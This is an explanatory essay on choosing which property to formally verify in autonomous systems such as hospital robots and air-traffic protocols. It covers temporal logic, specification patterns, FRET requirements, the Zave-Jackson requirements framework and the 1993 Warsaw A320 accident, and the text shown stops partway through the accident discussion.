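# Choosing which property to verify in an autonomous system

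## What a formal proof establishes about an autonomous system

Formal verification uses mathematical techniques to prove that a description of a system has a stated property. Engineers apply it to spacecraft, air traffic control and driverless trains, and increasingly to autonomous robots, vehicles and aircraft, which choose their own actions with little human intervention. Someone has to decide which property to prove, and a proof can be free of errors even if they choose the wrong one.

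Suppose a hospital requires that its medicine delivery robot not hurt people, and the developers prove that whenever a person is detected, a stop is commanded. The proof establishes only that when one signal in the robot's software comes on, another follows. It would still hold if the detector missed a patient lying on the floor, if the brakes did not respond to the command, or if a loaded robot at full speed could not stop before reaching someone. It would also hold if stopping caused harm. For example, the robot could halt in front of a resuscitation team, and the patient they were trying to reach could die.

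### Models, properties and counterexamples

A requirement, such as the hospital's, is a condition that people want to hold in the world. A property, usually written φ, is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that a tool can check. The tool checks φ against a model, M, a mathematical description of how the system works. For clarity, Rozier's *Specification* (2016) separates φ, which describes the behaviour people require, from M, which describes the machinery, and treats verification as checking whether they match. The notation M ⊨ φ, read "M satisfies φ", means that φ is true of every run of M.

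In the simplest case, M is a finite-state machine. Each state determines which atomic propositions (basic true-or-false statements, such as person_detected) are true. Some states are starting states, and transitions lead from each state to its possible successors. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins at a starting state and follows the transitions.

A model checker is a program that decides whether M ⊨ φ. It first negates φ. For the corridor robot, the negation describes the runs in which a person is detected at some point and no stop command ever follows. The checker turns this negation into a second machine that accepts exactly those bad runs, and steps it together with M. The combined machine has only the runs of M that violate φ. If the checker searches it and finds no run, M satisfies φ; otherwise, the checker prints a run state by state as a counterexample. It can do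 this even when bad runs are endless, because a finite machine with any bad run has one that ends by repeating a loop, and the checker can print the path to the loop and the loop itself. If the robot's software ignored its detector while waiting for a lift, for example, the checker would print a run in which the robot calls the lift, a person steps in front, the lift never arrives, and the robot keeps edging towards the doors forever.

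Model checking covers every run, whereas testing covers only a sample. As Luckcuck (2020) points out in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, this exposes model checking to state-space explosion, in which the number of states can grow until no search is feasible. In *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, Zhao and Rozier (2012) describe an air-traffic study whose full model had 97 true-or-false variables, which allow up to 2⁹⁷ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹. To keep the model even that small, they included only three aircraft, having agreed with the system's designers that three were enough to reason about every meaningful corner case.

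The study also shows how a counterexample can lead to a better design. Zhao and Rozier examined a NASA design in which a human controller and several automated systems share the job of keeping aircraft apart. One of these systems, a ground program called TSAFE, takes over when two aircraft are less than a minute from coming too close. Zhao and Rozier checked that once an aircraft has passed to TSAFE, it no longer carries out the controller's commands. The checker found a run in which it does. TSAFE detects an urgent conflict between aircraft 1 and aircraft 3 and sends a manoeuvre to aircraft 3 alone. Just before TSAFE takes control of aircraft 1, the controller sends aircraft 1 a command. Nobody has told its pilot about the transfer, and no higher-priority command arrives, so the pilot obeys the controller and may fly back into the conflict. The designers changed the protocol so that TSAFE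 would also send a "hold current route" command in such cases.

The properties that passed were proved only of M, though, and M leaves out errors and failures that can occur in real airspace. Zhao and Rozier assume that at least one component detects every conflict, the automated systems always compute correct manoeuvres, controllers and pilots make no mistakes, no hardware fails and no message gets lost. These assumptions were reasonable for a study of the protocol alone, but they limit its theorems to an airspace in which, for example, radios always work. Zhao and Rozier warn that a positive result need not answer "the real question", which is whether the system behaves as its designers intend.

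### Writing a property down

English is too loose for a model checker, so developers write φ in a temporal logic, a logic with operators for time. The one that recurs most in this field is linear temporal logic (LTL). It combines atomic propositions by means of "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds four operators that refer to the states of a run:

- G, "always". G ¬(lid_open ∧ moving): the robot never moves with its lid open.
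- F, "eventually". F at_ward_4: the robot reaches ward 4 at some point.
- X, "next". X lamp_on: the warning lamp is on in the next state.
- U, "until". lid_locked U badge_read: the lid stays locked until a nurse presents a badge, and at some point a nurse does.

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that must inspect the windows on one floor of a building. It specifies the task by joining formulas with "and", using one F ("eventually") formula for each window. The combined formula doesn't specify the order of the visits or whether the robot must return for a second look, though a security guard would probably assume that it should return.

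The corridor property can now take an exact form:

G(person_detected → F stop_commanded)

The formula means that in every state of every run, if a person is detected, a stop is commanded in that state or a later one. This common form, "whenever P, eventually Q", is called the response pattern, and it belongs to a catalogue of reusable templates known as specification patterns.

Computer scientists divide properties into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as with the open lid. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as with the arrival at ward 4. If the robot breaks a safety property, its log contains the moment it did so. No finite log can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. The corridor formula is a liveness property, so a robot satisfies it even if it commands its stop ten minutes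 after detecting a person.

The developers could replace F with X, so that the command must come in the very next state. This makes the property a safety property, although the number of milliseconds between states then depends on the model. Alternatively, they could use a logic that represents real time. Sogokon and colleagues describe two, metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic, in which an "eventually" can have a deadline of T time units.

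"Safety" in this technical sense is narrower and odder than the everyday word. A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies any property of the form "never collide with anything", as long as nobody walks into it. Vehicle specifications therefore often pair a safety property with a liveness property. An example is "reach B without touching anything on the way", which is called a reach-avoid specification. Sogokon and colleagues observe that industry also counts deadlines, stability and the absence of oscillation as safety, along with some properties that a logician would class as liveness.

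LTL cannot express some conditions, such as that the robot *could* always get back to its charger, whether or not it ever does. An LTL formula applies to one run at a time, and this condition depends on alternative futures. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express it. Zhao and Rozier needed CTL to check that a controller facing a TSAFE alert had three options in the model: resolve the conflict by hand, hand it to TSAFE, or wait.

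### Building the right product

All of this machinery is used after somebody has chosen φ. Engineers have long had separate words for the two jobs, verification and validation. In the *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* definition that Luckcuck uses, verification checks that the output of an activity meets the specifications that earlier activities imposed on it, while validation checks that the product fulfils its intended purpose. The excerpt from *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* on GlobalSpec credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the best-known version, from 1984, in which verification means asking "am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "am I building the right product?".

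Boehm (1979) wrote in *Software Engineering* that engineers who accept an arbitrary set of specifications and turn it into a correct program have not met their full responsibility, and that they must also help develop an appropriate set.

A verification result, M ⊨ φ, means that a mathematical model M satisfies a formal property φ. Sogokon and colleagues note that this result applies to the real machine and the people around it only if φ captures the intended meaning of the words it formalises and M is a faithful abstraction of the machine. A model checker cannot confirm either condition by checking φ against M, because φ and M are its inputs. Rozier describes this dependence as "garbage in, garbage out".

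### What autonomy adds

The argument so far would also apply to a lift or a pacemaker. Autonomy makes the choice of property harder in several ways. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, defines an autonomous system as one that people tell what to achieve and that decides how to achieve it. This definition excludes a robot in an assembly plant, however clever, because its owners strictly control its surroundings and can predict everything it will do.

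A hospital corridor is a more open environment than a plant, because visitors bring balloons and dogs, and cleaners leave the floor wet. Designers can model only the conditions they think of. Leahy and colleagues state that unknown aspects of the environment are impossible to model, so the designer has to rely on expectations about what could happen. Luckcuck calls the difference between the modelled environment and the real one the "reality gap", and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge to verification.

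The robot's detector is very likely a neural network trained on a large number of labelled images. Luckcuck contrasts such learned components with symbolic ones, whose rules a programmer has written out and a reader can inspect, and recommends keeping high-level decisions symbolic where lives depend on them. That helps with φ as it stands, but not with the property one would like to have next, "whenever a person is present, a person is detected", because nobody can write down what a person looks like in terms of pixels, which is why developers trained a network to do the detection.

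The remaining difficulty concerns decisions that people used to make. A porter who pushes a trolley down the same corridor has no specification. The hospital expects him to behave reasonably, and he knows without being told that he should wait for a slow walker and get out of the way of a running doctor. Leahy and colleagues write that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to state as a set of requirements for a machine.

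Translating rules for human operators into formal properties has been slow even in aviation, where the rule book is unusually thorough. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt by Webster and colleagues to verify the control system of an unmanned aircraft against the British Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words. The team formalised three short passages. One tells pilots what to do when two aircraft approach head-on and there is "danger of collision". The rule relies on pilots to recognise danger, but a formal version must define it as a condition that is true or false in every state.

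### Where the hours go

Preparing the inputs for verification, including the properties to check, can take much longer than the checking itself. The best-known figures come from Rozier, who calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in the field. In her air-traffic study with Zhao, she reports, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the computer spent under 10 hours checking them. A follow-on study compared many possible designs for a more complex version of the system. Producing the inputs for its 1,620 checks took over 1,000 person-hours, and the checks averaged about 5 minutes each, or some 135 hours of computing in all. Including the inputs for validation and for an analysis of component failures, the total was over 2,000 person-hours.

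| Study | People's time on inputs | Computer's time on checking |
|---|---|---|
| First air-traffic study | over 100 hours | under 10 hours |
| Follow-on study | over 1,000 hours | 1,620 checks of about 5 minutes |

The first figure is probably too low. In the original account, Zhao and Rozier spent about 100 person-hours just on interviews with the system's architects, and about three person-months building the full model and a simplified one.

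These hours cover both models and properties, and Rozier does not separate the two, so we cannot tell how long it took to choose φ. They also come from a single line of research on one air-traffic concept, and they are people's hours compared with computer hours, which are cheaper and easier to multiply. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that faster model checkers would have saved these teams little time. Rozier sees some hope of reducing the modelling work through synthesis, which constructs M automatically from φ, but teams would still have to supply φ.

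Part of the work was finding out what a requirement meant. Zhao and Rozier first required that an aircraft transferred to TSAFE's control never execute a controller's command. The checker immediately returned a counterexample, but it was a false alarm, because the controller had sent the command before the transfer and, under the protocol, TSAFE's own instruction would supersede it. They had to restrict the formula to cases where nothing superseded the old command before the checker found the dangerous run.

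### Structure and content

A formula can be wrong in its structure or its content. The *structure* of a property is its logical form, such as "whenever P, eventually Q". Its *content* consists of the conditions that P and Q stand for, the thresholds in those conditions, the assumptions under which the property is supposed to matter, and the choice of which properties to include in the specification. "Whenever a person is detected, a stop is eventually commanded" and "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches its charger" have the same structure but share no content. Developers can also change the content of the corridor property without changing its structure, for example by reducing the detection range behind person_detected from three metres to thirty centimetres. The model checker will process both versions in the same way, but the second doesn't require a stop until a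 person is within thirty centimetres of the robot.

These are working names. The literature uses several sets of terms for the distinction, and none is standard. In 1979 Boehm described it as a distinction between syntax and semantics, observing that a specification in a standardised format can still use a term such as "mode" without defining it precisely. He thought that fully formal specifications removed virtually all such imprecision. They do so inside the model, where person_detected is a variable with a definite value in every state. Writers on requirements treat the variable's relation to actual people separately, as a matter of domain assumptions, which are statements about how the world behaves. Sogokon and colleagues report that researchers who formalised German overtaking rules used the word "concretisation" for the step at which they had to decide what it means to endanger another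 driver.

Structure and content are not perfectly separate. When the developers replace F with X in the corridor formula, they change its structure, but they do so because of how long they judge a person can safely stand in front of a moving robot, which is a question of content.

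## Specification patterns and what they leave to the analyst

The logical structure of a property is easier to supply ready-made than its atomic propositions, because the same few forms recur across systems. An expert can write the temporal logic for a specification pattern once, and other engineers need only fill in the propositions.

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, used a lift to show why engineers might want one. Between the moment someone calls the lift to a floor and the moment its doors open there, the lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. The LTL version of that sentence is:

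```
G((call ∧ F open) →
  ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
  ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
  ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
  ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
  (¬atfloor U open))))))))))
```

The formula divides the wait into five stretches, with the lift alternately away from the floor and at it, starting and ending away. Any stretch may be empty, and the doors may open at the end of any of them. LTL has no operator for counting, so the writer has to spell out each arrival, and allowing a third would add two more levels of nesting. The nesting also makes it easy for an engineer to approve the formula without noticing a loophole. The last stretch ends just before the state in which the doors open, so a lift that arrives a third time and opens its doors in that same state satisfies the formula.

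### Eight patterns and five scopes

Dwyer and colleagues took the idea of a pattern from software design, where programmers had begun to publish proven solutions to recurring problems. Each entry in their catalogue has a name, a statement of intent, translations into several logics, examples, and notes on related patterns. They included a pattern if it appeared often, and did not try to make the set complete or as small as possible.

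| Pattern | Meaning | LTL, over a whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never occurs | G ¬P |
| Universality | P is true throughout | G P |
| Existence | P occurs at some point | F P |
| Bounded existence | P occurs exactly, at least or at most k times | grows with k, as for the lift |
| Response | Q follows every P | G(P → F Q) |
| Precedence | P does not occur until Q has occurred | F P → (¬P U (Q ∧ ¬P)) |
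| Chain response | one sequence of events follows another | depends on the sequences |
| Chain precedence | one sequence of events must come before another | depends on the sequences |

The precedence formula means that if P ever happens, Q must be true in some state before the first one where P is true. Suppose P is "the robot enters the pharmacy" and Q is "a pharmacist presents a badge". The robot may not enter before a pharmacist has presented a badge, or in the same state. After that it may enter any number of times, because the pattern does not require a new badge for each entry. The catalogue warns of both points.

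A pattern also has a scope, the part of a run over which it must hold. There are five:

- global: the whole run;
- before R: up to the first R;
- after Q: from the first Q onwards;
- between Q and R: every part of the run that starts with Q and ends with R;
- after Q until R: the same, except that the property still applies if R never comes.

Only the last two are easy to confuse. Suppose the medicine robot must keep its drawer shut from the time it leaves the pharmacy until it reaches the ward. The two scopes give

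G((leave ∧ ¬arrive ∧ F arrive) → (¬drawer_open U arrive))

G((leave ∧ ¬arrive) → (¬drawer_open W arrive))

where W, "weak until", is like U but does not require the awaited event to happen. If the robot breaks down in a stairwell and never arrives, the "between" formula places no restriction on that journey, so the drawer may spring open beside the stranded robot. The "after-until" formula keeps it shut. An engineer working from the English sentence alone might never think about the breakdown, but one who has to pick a scope from the list has some reason to.

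### How many specifications fit

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications to see whether people write specifications of these kinds. They came from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and students on a verification course, and covered systems ranging from hardware protocols to avionics and databases. The researchers sorted the specifications by hand and found that 511, or 92%, matched one of their patterns. Response accounted for 245, and response, universality and absence together made up about 80% of the sample. About 80% of the specifications had global scope.

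Dwyer and colleagues were generous in counting matches. A specification counted if it was logically equivalent to a template or a recognisable variant of one. They also counted 49 response properties that the catalogue had not provided for, and added notes on how to write them. In 41 of these, some other event must not come between P and Q, and in the other 8, Q must come in the very next state. About 10 specifications were clearly in error, because the formula contradicted its English description or made no sense. They counted these too where the intention was plain and fitted a pattern, so the 92% of specifications counted as matches includes some formulas that do not mean what their writers intended.

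More than half of the sample (304 specifications) came from the three researchers, their collaborators and their students. They wrote 139 of these after the catalogue existed, and all 139 matched it. Without those 139, the share that matched falls to 372 of 416, or 89%, so the finding does not depend on them.

The mix of patterns varies by field. *A Specification Patterns System for Discrete Event Systems Analysis* (Campos and Machado, 2013) sorted over 70 properties of industrial controllers into seven classes, three of which had no counterpart in the 1999 catalogue. One of the most common was "possibility", written in CTL as AG EF P, meaning that from every state the system can reach, some future leads to P. For example, the property that a robot can always get back to its charger has this form.

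### Patterns for robot missions

The 1999 patterns deal with events in general. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) built a catalogue for robots, which also have to go to places. They extracted 245 mission requirements written in English from 306 robotics papers and derived 22 patterns from them. Ten concern movement, such as visiting or patrolling a set of rooms, six concern avoidance, and six concern triggers, such as reacting to an event or waiting for one. "Delayed Reaction" is the response pattern, G(p₁ → F p₂), with p₂ restricted to a place or an action.

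Their opening example is the requirement that a robot visit the kitchen and the office. The English leaves the order open. Suppose the people who wrote it want the kitchen first. An expert might then write

F(kitchen ∧ F office)

which means that at some point the robot is in the kitchen, and at that point or later it is in the office. A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula, because nothing in it rules out an early visit. If the robot is fetching coffee, the extra trip wastes a minute. If it is supposed to disinfect its wheels in one room before it enters the other, the extra trip defeats the purpose. Menghi and colleagues repair the formula by adding an "until" clause:

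F(kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen)

The repaired formula requires the robot to stay out of the office until it has been to the kitchen. In the catalogue, the faulty formula is the template for "Sequenced Visit" and the repaired one is the template for "Ordered Visit". A third pattern, "Strict Ordered Visit", also stops the robot from returning to the kitchen before it has been to the office. An engineer who chooses Ordered Visit gets the extra clause without having to think of it. A template can prevent this error because only the formula's structure was wrong, and "kitchen" and "office" refer to the same rooms before and after the repair.

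Menghi and colleagues evaluated the catalogue on 441 further requirements. They wrote five of these with Bosch and PAL Robotics, and real robots carried out the resulting plans. The other 436 came from two robot-programming tools, and two of the researchers separately tried to express each one in patterns. In 66 cases at least one of them judged that the patterns could not express the requirement, and in 102 cases at least one found it ambiguous. Both thought the remaining 268 were clear and expressible, but they chose different patterns for 156 of them. Some of the differing choices may describe the same behaviour, but the result suggests that picking a pattern involves a good deal of interpretation, even for the people who designed the catalogue.

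They also tested the catalogue on 1,251 specifications already written in temporal logic and reported that it covered 1,154, again 92%. One tool supplied 1,216 of the specifications, and only 424 of those matched a pattern or a simple combination of patterns on the first pass. The researchers then added trigger patterns, which covered 442 more, and rewrote 155 formulas that used past-time operators, 129 of which then matched. The total reaches 1,154 only if it also includes 127 statements about the system's initial state, which contain no temporal operator and match no pattern. The 92% therefore measures coverage after the researchers had fitted the catalogue to the test set.

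Konrad and Cheng extended the 1999 patterns to real-time requirements, and Grunske extended them to probabilistic ones. *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2024) supplies 22 quantitative patterns for properties such as the time a task takes, the energy it uses and the chance that it fails. The patterns could express 20 of the 21 published requirements in a benchmark, and the accompanying tool could translate 15 of those 20 into a logic that a probabilistic model checker accepts. With such patterns, the hospital can require a stop within some number of seconds with some minimum probability, but the analyst still has to find the right value for each.

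### Requirements in structured English

Many engineers would rather not write temporal logic at all. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write in a restricted English called FRETISH and generates the logic from it. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe a FRETISH sentence as having five fields around the word "shall":

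- scope: the mode of operation in which the requirement applies;
- condition: what sets it off;
- component: the part of the system that must comply;
- timing: when it must comply, for example "immediately", "at the next timepoint", "always" or "eventually";
- response: what must then be true.

The corridor property becomes "whenever person_detected Robot shall eventually satisfy stop_commanded". A newer version of the language has a further optional field for probability.

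In FRETISH, the word that introduces a condition can change the meaning of a requirement. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, explain that "upon" and "if" introduce a trigger, which counts only at the moment the condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies for as long as the condition lasts. With the timing set to "immediately", "upon person_detected" requires a single stop command when the person first appears, and the robot may then start moving again while the person is still in front of it. "Whenever person_detected" requires the command in every state until the person has gone. Etumi and colleagues report that using FRET made them consider which of the two each requirement needed.

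FRET requires only the component and the response, and if the writer leaves out the timing, it fills in "eventually". Farrell and colleagues give a requirement with no timing for an aircraft engine controller: if a sensor is faulty while the controller is tracking the pilot's commands, the controller "shall satisfy" its control objectives. On its own, this requirement would allow an engine to misbehave for an hour and then recover. Across the four case studies in their paper, 66 of the 211 requirements they put into FRETISH either had no timing or specified "eventually".

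Researchers had already written the 2019 robot patterns in FRETISH and expanded the catalogue to 28 patterns. Etumi and colleagues applied it to 116 requirements from the literature on space missions, including those of Mars rovers and free-flying robots on the International Space Station. Only 41 fitted an existing pattern unchanged. Another 52 were variants, often because the requirement applied in only one operating mode. The team defined five new patterns for 18 others, including one for keeping out of a forbidden zone. The English requirements often didn't specify timing, so the team mostly inferred it from their understanding of the mission.

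One example concerns Int-Ball2, a camera robot on the space station. The source describes a robot that detects when its battery is low and returns to its dock to recharge. In FRETISH, this becomes a requirement that whenever the robot's power is at or below a safe level, the robot shall at the next timepoint be in recharge mode. The pattern is a sensible choice, but the phrases that fill its two blanks differ in meaning from the source. The condition is now that the battery is low, rather than that the robot detects it is low. Returning to the dock has been replaced by a software mode, which the robot could enter without ever reaching the dock.

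*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) provides nine templates and automates nearly every step from a filled-in template to a verified claim in a safety argument, but people still have to fill in the template. In its running example, a robot checks the air for dangerous gas and must drop a flag if it detects any. The completed template requires that when a "stop" event occurs, a "flag" event also occurs. The stop event is a message that the robot's gas-analysis software sends to its movement software when it finds a dangerous gas. If the analysis software failed to recognise the gas, no stop event would occur and no flag would drop, but the property would still hold. The tool requires each blank to contain an expression of the right type, and "stop" meets that requirement.

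### One pattern, four properties

The corridor robot shows how much these choices matter when the structure stays fixed. In the response pattern, G(P → F Q), each blank has at least two candidates. P could be person_present, meaning a person is in the robot's path, or person_detected, meaning the detector reports one. Q could be robot_stopped, meaning the wheels have come to rest, or stop_commanded, meaning the software has told them to stop.

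The three columns of results below show different ways for the robot to fail a patient who is lying on the floor. In the first, the detector misses him, and the robot never stops or commands a stop again. In the second, the robot detects him and commands a stop, but the brakes do not respond and the robot never stops. In the third, everything works, but so slowly that the robot stops only after it has hit him.

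| P | Q | Detector misses the patient | Brakes do not respond | Robot stops after the collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person_present | robot_stopped | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| person_present | stop_commanded | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| person_detected | robot_stopped | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| person_detected | stop_commanded | permitted | permitted | permitted |

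The property the developers proved, in the bottom row, permits all three failures. The property in the top row forbids two of them, but no choice of P and Q from this list forbids the collision, because "eventually" has no deadline.

Even the entries marked "forbidden" are weaker than they look, because any later stop satisfies F Q, whatever the reason for it. A robot that runs over an undetected patient at 9 a.m. and parks at its charger at noon satisfies all four versions. In a real corridor, a robot with failed brakes also stops eventually, when it hits a wall or its battery runs out.

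A deadline fixes this problem, but the right deadline depends on what Q stands for. Suppose the robot travels at no more than 1.5 metres per second and the patient comes into its path three metres ahead. If Q is robot_stopped, a deadline of just under two seconds is enough, because the robot cannot cover three metres in that time. If Q is stop_commanded, the deadline must also allow for braking. At a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1.125 metres to stop. That leaves 1.875 metres to travel at full speed, so the deadline is 1.25 seconds. With a two-second deadline, the robot could reach the patient before it began to brake. If the patient steps out of a doorway one metre ahead, no deadline will help, because the robot needs more than a metre to stop.

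Developers might still choose the bottom row, mainly because it is the easiest to check. The signals person_detected and stop_commanded are variables in the robot's software, so a model of the software is enough. To check the top row, M has to include people, floors and brakes. Campos and Machado describe the same choice for factory controllers, where engineers can model the controller alone or together with the machinery it controls, which they call the plant. Some properties can be proved only with the plant included, but the more detailed the plant model is, the more states the checker must search. So developers may end up with the weaker content because that was what their model could represent.

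### From "most specifications fit" to "patterns solve specification"

All four versions in the table would count as matches in the 1999 survey. Each would be classified as a response property with global scope, and the classification would not show that one of them permits failures that another forbids. The 92% match rate is therefore good evidence about the shapes of the formulas people write, but tells us very little about whether those formulas are the right ones.

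Dwyer and colleagues write that the exact choice of requirements to check, and how to express them in terms of the model, "is usually left to the analyst". In the corridor, this leaves the analyst with the two decisions about content that matter most, namely whether to have a property about stopping at all and what P and Q stand for. Campos and Machado similarly write that an engineer must first identify a system's relevant properties, which takes knowledge of that particular system, and then express them correctly in logic. Their patterns are meant to help with the second step. They add that many of the papers they surveyed gave little information about which properties the researchers had verified or where those properties had come from.

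The surveys also covered only specifications that somebody had written, so a requirement that everyone had overlooked could not count as a failure to match. The space catalogue gives some idea of what may be missing. Etumi and colleagues showed their new patterns to five experts from NASA, the Japanese space agency JAXA and elsewhere. Almost all of them remarked that no patterns covered error handling, fault tolerance or recovery from failure, and several noted that the patterns contained no assumptions about the unpredictable environments in which the robots work. In one new pattern, a robot that has lost its connection keeps trying until the connection returns. The experts pointed out that in practice the robot should give up after a while and do something else, such as switch to a power-saving mode or turn its solar panels towards the sun. The catalogue lacked this requirement because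 the papers from which its patterns came did not include it.

Specification patterns were never meant to supply a property's content, so its absence is not a fault in them. The problem arises when a developer, a manager or a regulator takes "we used a validated pattern" to mean that the whole property has been validated. Menghi and colleagues validated their 2019 templates by inspecting each one by hand and testing combinations of them on 12 randomly generated buildings, with a model checker and a simulator. This shows that Ordered Visit enforces an order, but no such test could check whether a given robot ought to visit those rooms in that order.

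### What patterns do well

The best argument for patterns is that they help prevent structural errors, which are common and sometimes as dangerous as errors of content. Even an expert might write something like the faulty kitchen formula. Anyone choosing between the Sequenced Visit and Ordered Visit patterns learns that the two differ and has to find out which one the customer wants.

Smith, Avrunin and colleagues, in *PROPEL*, took this use of patterns further. They had tried to apply the 1999 catalogue to real requirements and found that it passed over differences that mattered. In their experience, properties were often "almost" correct, and analysts could spend a long time trying to verify one before they discovered that it was wrong. So they turned each pattern into a set of questions. For the response pattern there are six, each with two answers, which makes 64 versions of "Q follows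 P". Put to the corridor robot, they would run roughly as follows:

- May the robot detect a person several times before it commands a stop?
- May it command more than one stop afterwards?
- May anything else happen between the detection and the command?
- May it command a stop before it has detected anyone?
- Must it detect a person at some point?
- Does the rule apply again to the next person?

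The last question, whether the requirement repeats, would matter most to a patient, since a robot could satisfy the non-repeating version by stopping for the first person it met and nobody after that. Users answer the questions by choosing English phrases or editing a diagram, and the tool keeps the two consistent. None of the six questions covers whether the detector works. In their worked example of a lift, Smith and colleagues assume that the analyst has already found the events that correspond to pushing the button and closing the doors.

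Writing requirements in a structured form sometimes reveals missing content, since a blank field for timing gives an engineer a reason to ask how fast the system must respond. Farrell and colleagues began their work on the engine controller with 14 requirements from their industrial partner, Collins Aerospace. The set grew to 42 as they translated it into FRETISH, and the 28 additions came from talking to the company's engineers and reading its test cases. The partners said that seeing their requirements in FRET's English and diagrams helped them consider the system from different perspectives.

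Dwyer and colleagues also compared the specifications that they and their associates had written before and after the catalogue existed. Of the 165 earlier specifications, 5% had a scope other than global, compared with 33% of the 139 later ones. Some of the more complex patterns, such as the chains, appeared only in the later group. The catalogue may have led them to write properties they would previously have found too awkward to attempt, but they may also have been working on different systems by then, and they were hardly typical users. They believed that patterns make specifications quicker to write and more likely to be correct, but acknowledged that only experiments with human subjects could settle this. Their evidence in 1999 was mostly one researcher's experience of teaching a master's course.

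## From a requirement in the world to a property of the machine

A hospital cares about its patients, while the developers of its robot can most easily prove things about signals in software. In the 1990s two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, worked out what else must be true before a proof about the signals tells the hospital anything about the patients. Their framework reached its mature form in a 1997 paper called "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". It uses three kinds of statement:

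- Requirements, R: what people want to be true of the environment, meaning the part of the world that the machine is supposed to affect.
- Specifications, S: what the machine must do at its interface with the environment. They may mention only things that the machine can sense or control, such as a sensor reading or a motor command.
- Domain assumptions, K: how the environment behaves, whatever the machine does.

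Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" where requirements are concerned. Customers want something to happen further along a chain of causes that the machine starts, and rarely want anything from the machine itself.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift to show how the chain works. Passengers want the car to stop at their floor. The controller can only read a sensor near each floor and switch the motor on or off. Jackson connects the passengers' requirement to the controller with two facts about the lift. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car coasted only 6 inches, perhaps because it was full, the same controller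 would still meet its specification but would leave a 2.25-inch step that people could trip over.

Zave and Jackson express the developers' obligation as a relation between the three kinds of statement:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S, with no further facts about the environment. (Jackson's own letter for the assumptions is E, and some textbooks use D.) For the corridor robot, leaving deadlines aside, the argument might be:

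- S: G(person_detected → F stop_commanded)
- K₁: G(person_present → person_detected)
- K₂: G(stop_commanded → F robot_stopped)
- R: G(person_present → F robot_stopped)

If a person is present, K₁ guarantees a detection, S guarantees a command, and K₂ guarantees that the robot stops. If the robot fails to detect a patient, K₁ is false, and if its brakes fail, K₂ is false. In either case the robot still satisfies S, but R no longer follows.

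Verification normally establishes only that the machine satisfies S. Jackson intended specifications to divide the work between people who know the environment, who show that S is enough to achieve R, and programmers, who then build a machine that satisfies S without needing to know K or R. As a result, the people who run the proof tool may never see the assumptions that make their proof useful.

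Some requirements cannot be met by any specification for the existing equipment, because the equipment cannot detect what they depend on. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot tell who pressed which button, so this customer needs different equipment. Similarly, a robot whose only sensor scans at chest height cannot detect a patient on the floor, so a requirement that depends on detecting one also calls for different equipment.

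### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of its pilots and one of its 64 passengers died. The accident has become a standard example in courses on requirements. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, present it to students in roughly this form:

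- R: the pilots can engage reverse thrust exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: the pilots can engage reverse thrust exactly when the wheel sensors send pulses.
- K₁: the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels are turning.
- K₂: the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Reverse thrust redirects the engines' power forwards to slow the aircraft. R follows from the other three statements because each equates two conditions and together they form a chain. On a wet runway, however, tyres can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water. The aircraft is then moving on the runway but its wheels are not turning, so K₂ is false. The software satisfies S by blocking reverse thrust when the pilots need it.

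The real system was different. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the condition for reverse thrust had nothing to do with turning wheels. The aircraft had three means of braking, each with its own condition:

| Means of braking | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reverse thrust | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
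| Spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) | Both shock absorbers are compressed, or the wheels on both main gears are turning at a rate equivalent to more than 72 knots |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main gears are turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that a computer works out |

The right landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Four seconds later the pilots set the levers to full reverse, but the left shock absorber did not compress for another five seconds, during which the aircraft covered about 410 metres. Reverse thrust and the spoilers then started to work, and the wheel brakes about four seconds later.

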